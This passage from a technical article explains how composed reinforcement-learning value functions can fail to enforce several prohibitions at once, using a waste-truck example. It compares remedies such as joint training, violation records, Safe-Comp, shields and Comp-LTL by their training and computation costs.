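Errors in learned probabilities have a similar effect. If the estimated risk for one prohibition may be wrong by half a percentage point, the truck has to keep the estimate at or below 0.5% to be sure that the true risk is within 1%. Adding ten such estimates for the union bound also adds their errors, so the total may be wrong by as much as five percentage points.

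### What the slip experiments measured

In 2026, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested both composition methods with slip probabilities of 0, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. A slip replaced the agent's move with one of the other three directions, chosen at random, but never affected "stay". They used grids with 4, 8 and 16 destinations and retrained every value function for each slip probability. In the largest grid, each function received 400,000 training steps. They then composed policies for 682 sets of wanted destinations and ran each policy 200 times, for up to 100 steps, with three separate training runs.

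Both methods stayed close to the optimum when slips were rare and fell below it when they were frequent. The original method, which applies "and", "or" and "not" to learned values, declined more sharply than the method that selects values from the universal and empty tasks. The table shows how much higher the average return was with selection than with the original method in the 16-destination grid, for each share of negated terms in the formula.

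| Negated terms | Observations | No slips | 30% slips | 50% slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.200 |
| 20–40% | 146 | 0.027 | 0.101 | 0.509 |
| 40–60% | 1,497 | 0.008 | 0.106 | 0.846 |
| 60–80% | 184 | 0.030 | 0.226 | 1.343 |
| 80–100% | 7 | 0.035 | 0.301 | 2.343 |

At a slip probability of 50%, the advantage grows steadily with the share of negated terms. It also grows steadily in the grid with eight destinations, from −0.330 to 1.440. There is no clear trend in the smallest grid, but it has at most six tasks in each group. The top and bottom rows of the table are also based on very few observations.

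Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suggest that the cause is error passing from one operation to the next, especially through negation. The experiment's design supports this explanation, because slips never made the agent stop by accident, so both methods would have produced identical values if learning had been perfect. The difference between them must therefore come from errors in the learned values, which are harder to avoid when the same action gives different results. This is consistent with the limit of 3ε for formulas of any length, since a formula with more negated terms has more chances of coming close to that limit.

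The results don't show how often the agent broke a prohibition. With these rewards, the difference of 0.846 in the middle row could mean that the original method stopped in forbidden rooms on 40% more of its trips, or that its trips were about eight steps longer.

The advantage disappeared in the image-based video game, where the two methods had almost identical returns at every slip probability and both stayed below the optimum. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof point out that only one of the five tasks used negation, and only once. So the game, like the 2020 experiments, didn't test a combination of several prohibitions, where the error bounds suggest the largest errors.

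Other results with neural networks are also averages. *Skill Machines* (2022) extends the Boolean task algebra to instructions that unfold over time, and tests it in a game with moving targets. Policies composed from imperfectly learned skills were very close to optimal on average in four tasks. An average doesn't limit the probability of a violation, so a designer who needs such a limit has to count violations directly. About 300 trips without a violation are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. If ten prohibitions share that 1% equally, each has a limit of 0.1%, and testing each one separately takes about 3,000 trips without a violation.

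## Ways to restore the guarantee and what they cost

Two route prohibitions can fail when combined, even with perfectly learned values and deterministic transitions, because neither value function contains the route that satisfies both. To restore the guarantee, a designer has to supply that route. The agent can learn it before anyone asks for the combination, or find it on a map. It can also keep a more cautious policy in reserve and switch to it when it predicts a violation.

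### Training the combinations in advance

Leahy and colleagues propose two remedies. In the first, the agent learns "not C and not D" as a single task instead of combining two separately trained prohibitions. The truck then takes the detour at the one-way door. The agent can still use "and" to combine the joint prohibition with any goal it has learned.

A set of n prohibitions has 2^n − 1 combinations with at least one in force, or 1,023 for ten. Learning a value function for each combination would take about 2 billion steps, at 2 million steps each, which is what Leahy and colleagues allowed for training with penalties in their image grid. With five goals, the agent would need 5 + 1,023 = 1,028 value functions, still fewer than the 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 needed to train every goal with every combination, including the one with no prohibitions.

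Few systems need all the combinations. Leahy and colleagues point out that a prohibition that always applies can go into the rewards of every task, so only those that a user may switch on or off count towards n. If no more than two of the ten ever apply at once, 55 tasks are enough, and if no more than three do, 175 are. But the designer has to know these limits before training. If a user asks for a combination outside the list, the agent has to either train again or take the minimum of separate value functions and risk looping or driving into a trap.

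### Storing more routes to each destination

The second remedy gives the value function another input, a list of labelled zones that the truck may cross at a reduced penalty. The agent learns a separate set of routes for each list. The reduced penalty must still outweigh any detour, so that the truck takes a road with no labelled zones if there is one.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for each step, 30 for entering a zone on the list, 900 for entering any other labelled zone and 27,000 for entering the zone named in the task. In the earlier example, the truck went through the one-way door because the detour contained a third labelled zone, E. With E on the list, the detour is worth −38 under both prohibitions and the door is worth −903, so the truck takes the detour.

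However, the agent has to ignore every stored list that includes a zone it must currently avoid. If a list includes both C and D, a truck that must avoid one of them can cross the other with little loss of reward. The door is then worth −33 in both tasks, which is more than −38, so the truck drives into the trap again. Leahy and colleagues argue that a negated task gives a very low value to any stored route through the zone it forbids. Here, though, each task's route crosses only the zone that the other task forbids, so neither task gives its route a very low value.

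With k lists, the table of values is k times as large. Covering every possible layout takes k = 2^|G| lists, where |G| is the number of labelled places. The map that Leahy and colleagues use for their waste truck has eight such places, so it would need 256 lists. They recommend this remedy only when the designer knows that a few lists will do, for instance because the zones are far apart. Their experiments use joint training or no remedy.

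Both remedies store much the same routes. A list of every zone except C and D makes the truck avoid those two wherever it can, as the joint prohibition does. Storing routes by list saves training only if a few lists can be reused for many combinations.

### Recording what the agent has broken

In *Skill Machines*, the state includes a record of the constraints the agent has broken so far. Entering zone C adds C to the record, and nothing removes it. The truck's state is then its square plus its record, so each destination has several versions, such as "at the plant with nothing broken" and "at the plant with C broken".

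This turns a route prohibition into a destination prohibition. When the truck stops, its record lacks C if and only if the truck stayed out of C for the whole trip. So the designer can express "never enter C" by giving the high reward for stopping without C in the record and the low reward for stopping with it.

No task needs a penalty for driving through a zone, so the rewards along the way are the same in every task. The transitions are the same too, because entering C changes the record whether or not the current task forbids it. If transitions are deterministic, the conditions for exact composition hold again. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also explain that the Boolean operators apply directly to these skills because they share states and transitions.

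The one-way door example shows the effect. Each step has a penalty of 1, and stopping gives 10 at a wanted destination and 0 at an unwanted one. The table gives the value of the best route to each destination from the starting square.

| Destination | Steps | Avoid C | Avoid D | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant, nothing broken | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Plant, C broken | 3 | −3 | 7 | −3 |
| Plant, D broken | 3 | 7 | −3 | −3 |

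Under either prohibition alone, the truck goes through the door and crosses the other zone, for a value of 7. Under both, the highest value is 2, so the truck takes the eight-step detour. The two separate policies still use different routes, but those routes now lead to different destinations, so taking the minimum no longer conflates them. The record also prevents looping, because the best route to "plant, nothing broken" is the same in both tasks.

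As with any destination prohibition, the difference between the two stopping rewards has to exceed the extra travel cost, here five steps.

The record also restores other parts of the logic. The agent can compute "never enter C" by negating a task that rewards stopping with C in the record, without training the prohibition separately. "Not C or not D" now rules out entering both zones, even at different times, because a record with both letters satisfies neither half. The comparison with the empty task also works for route prohibitions. At the fork, the truck can no longer reach the plant with a clean record, so the difference is 0 for every destination and the agent can detect the conflict. At the start, the difference for the clean destination is 10, which shows that the agent can still keep both prohibitions.

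The main drawback is the number of records. Ten prohibitions have 2^10 = 1,024 possible records, so each square and each destination has up to 1,024 versions. An extended value function covers every pair of state and destination, so its table could be about a million times as large. Because a record never loses an entry, only 3^10 = 59,049 pairs of present and final record are possible, but that would still make the table tens of thousands of times as large. A neural network needs only ten more inputs, but it has to learn from examples how each record affects the best route.

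Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof note that *Skill Machines* already trains only two extended value functions. The agent therefore learns two large functions instead of 1,023 smaller ones. To learn them, it has to practise routes that break each prohibition, so the designer needs a simulator or has to accept violations during training. The designer also needs to know in advance which zones anyone might forbid, but not which combinations of them.

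The theorems of the Boolean task algebra guarantee exactness for one Boolean task at a time. *Skill Machines* chains such tasks to follow longer instructions, with near-optimal behaviour and no further learning. Bergeron, Serlin and Leahy (2024) write in *Comp-LTL* that this method needn't retrain from scratch for a new instruction but needs fine-tuning to guarantee that the agent satisfies it. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof test *Skill Machines* in a robot simulation where the record has a single entry, for driving into blue regions, so the test does not combine two recorded prohibitions.

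Composition is no longer exact on icy roads. The truck controls when it stops but not whether it slides into D, and a single slide changes which destinations it can still reach.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

In *Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition* (2026), Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall keep the state as it is and instead train two value functions, in a system called Safe-Comp. They train the direct function with a reward for reaching a goal, whatever regions lie on the way. They train the cautious function with an added penalty for entering any other labelled region. If the truck starts outside every labelled region, its cautious policy enters only the goal, so it obeys any combination of prohibitions without needing information about which ones apply.

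Safe-Comp combines goals by its own rules:

- A or B: the higher of the two values
- A and B: the sum of the two values
- not A: the highest value among all the other goals

The rule for "and" can fail even without a prohibition. Suppose a place with label A is one square to the agent's left, a place with label B is one square to its right, and a place with both labels is three squares up. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.9, moving left is worth 1 for A and 0.81 for B, while moving up is worth 0.81 for each. The values add up to 1.81 for left and 1.62 for up, so the agent moves left to a place that has only label A. The rule for "not" sends the agent to some other goal but does not keep it out of A on the way, so avoidance depends on switching to the cautious policy.

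To decide where to switch, a program follows the direct policy from each state. If the next step would leave the permitted area or return to a square already visited on that run, the program uses the cautious policy's action instead. This procedure takes no further learning, but the program has to repeat it for each new task, and the environment must be deterministic and unchanged since training.

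Chen and colleagues tested this in a grid of nine rooms, where the agent had to reach the top-right room without entering the top-left one. From one starting square, the shortest permitted route takes 25 steps. The cautious policy took 30 because it also went around a permitted room. The combined policy took 28 and still avoided the top-left room. The example shows that switching can shorten a cautious route, but it covers only one prohibition and one starting square.

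According to the abstract, "safety rules are never violated", but in the body of the paper this depends on the cautious policy being safe and free of dead ends and loops wherever the direct policy might lead the agent, not only at the start. At the one-way door, the direct policy drives the truck through because the next square is not forbidden. One step later, both branches are forbidden and the program switches to the cautious policy, which also has to enter C or D. If the truck had followed the cautious policy from the start, it would have taken the detour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method switches only at the step of a predicted violation, but they discuss this as a cause of unnecessarily long routes.

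Chen and colleagues state another limit that directly affects prohibitions. If labelled regions touch or overlap, the cautious policy treats them as one island and does not learn to reach one part while avoiding another. An agent that has to do this may therefore have no cautious policy to fall back on. They advise designers to keep the regions separate, as in the nine rooms and the two other grids they used for complex tasks.

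A shield is a similar safeguard that checks further ahead. The one in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model of the environment to calculate the risk of every action in every state, and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, a shield for "never enter C or D" would block the door from the start. In one experiment, an agent had to pass a slippery cliff without sliding into lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the agent earned high rewards early in training and had few violations. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava. However, a threshold above zero limits the risk of each action separately, so the risks can still add up over a trip, as they did at the icy corners.

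If the designer has an accurate model, a shield for a new combination of prohibitions needs a new calculation but no new learning. Control engineers face a similar task with filters that adjust a vehicle's controls to keep it safe. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) derives conditions for finding, before the system runs, the states in which such a filter can meet several requirements at once.

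### Planning around the prohibitions

Comp-LTL handles prohibitions in a planner instead of in the learned values. Bergeron and colleagues train one minimum-violation skill for each label. They then build a map of the regions and mark each connection with the skills that would take the agent across it. If a skill might lead to several regions, they keep it only on the connection to the nearest one, or remove it from all the connections if no region is nearest. The planner then searches the map for a sequence of skills that satisfies the instruction.

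This can solve the earlier example where the truck looped because the only permitted road to the plant crossed a third labelled zone, E. A planner can send the truck to E first and then to the plant. Each trip has a route that crosses no other labelled region, so the skills steer the truck along those routes and it avoids both C and D.

Bergeron and colleagues give short proofs that the finished map is deterministic, that it contains no connection the skills can't follow, and that a plan found on it satisfies the instruction. The proofs assume that the skills behave exactly as minimum-violation policies should. The map also has to show every restriction on movement that matters. If the start and the fork behind the one-way door were merged into one region, the map would wrongly show that the truck could still reach the detour from the fork.

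Comp-LTL's skills took 32% longer to train than those of the original Boolean task algebra, or 75 to 90 hours each for the three colours. After that, Comp-LTL processed each of four new instructions in less than 0.1 seconds, while a method that trains a new policy for each instruction took 22 minutes to eight and a half hours. Comp-LTL satisfied all four instructions without collecting any unwanted objects, but only one, "collect something blue and never a square", contained a prohibition. The agent may take a longer route than necessary because the planner counts regions instead of steps.

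*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) gives an exact result for certain tasks with several stages. It computes the value function of a later stage first and uses it as the end condition of an earlier one, so the earlier stage's value reflects whether the agent can still complete the later stage. The truck lacks this information at the one-way door, but each new task needs another such calculation.

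### One policy for every combination

The agent can also learn a single policy that takes the list of prohibitions as an input. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) trains such a policy on randomly chosen pairs of a goal and a set of things to avoid. For each pair, the agent learns a safety value function for the whole set, so the constraints are combined before learning. Where a violation is inevitable, the agent ignores the goal and limits the worst violation, as in the method of Yu and colleagues.

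Encoding the goal and the things to avoid directly takes |AP| + 2^|AP| bits, where |AP| is the number of basic labels, so ten labels would take 1,034 bits. Guo and colleagues use a smaller input, since the agent needs only information about which places to reach and which to avoid. Suppose a robot has one distance sensor for blue regions and another for green ones. If both colours are forbidden, the method takes the shorter of the two distances in each direction and passes these to the policy as a single reading. The policy therefore receives any combination of forbidden zones as one zone, and the size of the input doesn't depend on the number of prohibitions.

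This works only if the sensors for different labels are the same kind and a simple operation can merge their readings. The sensors also have to detect whatever affects the choice of route. A truck that can't detect the zones behind the one-way door has no basis for choosing the detour.

The method performed much better than earlier ones on instructions it had not trained on, but these experiments don't provide a guarantee for each combination. The training constraint is an average over the sampled combinations and states, so good results on common or easy combinations can hide violations on others. The agent also gives up on a goal after a time limit and tries an alternative if the instruction allows one, which helps with looping but can't undo a violation.

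### Costs for ten prohibitions

The table compares the remedies for the case where a user can switch ten prohibitions on and off. The guarantee in the fourth column is that the truck never enters a forbidden zone, assuming deterministic transitions and exact values.

| Remedy | What the designer must know before training | What the agent learns | Does the guarantee return? | What a new combination needs |
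|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint prohibitions | Which combinations users may request | Up to 1,023 value functions, plus one for each goal | Yes, wherever a permitted route exists | Nothing, if it is on the list |
| Extra routes | Which zones the truck may have to cross | Tables k times as large, with k up to 2^\|G\| | Yes, if the right list is stored and the agent ignores unsuitable ones | Nothing, if the stored lists cover it |
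| Record of violations | Which zones users may forbid | Two value functions with 1,024 versions of each square | Yes, if the stopping rewards are far enough apart | Only arithmetic |
| Safe-Comp | All labelled regions, in an environment that won't change | A direct and a cautious value function | Only if the cautious policy works wherever the switch occurs | A new check of every state |
| Comp-LTL | All labels | One skill for each label | Yes, if a plan exists and the map is accurate | A search of the map |
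| Policy with prohibitions as input | All labels and how to merge their sensor readings | One policy and its value functions | No | Only new inputs |

When there are few prohibitions, the record of violations preserves more of the original idea than the other methods do. Three prohibitions give only eight possible records, and the agent can follow every combination exactly after learning two value functions. With ten or more prohibitions, joint training can take less computation if users need only a few combinations.

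Adding an eleventh prohibition after training is harder. Joint training needs up to 1,024 further tasks. The record needs another entry, which doubles the number of versions of each square and requires retraining both functions. The cautious policy and the skills in Comp-LTL may already avoid the new zone if it had a label during training. Otherwise, they need retraining too. The policy that takes prohibitions as input may need only another sensor reading, but the designer would have to test how often it enters the new zone.
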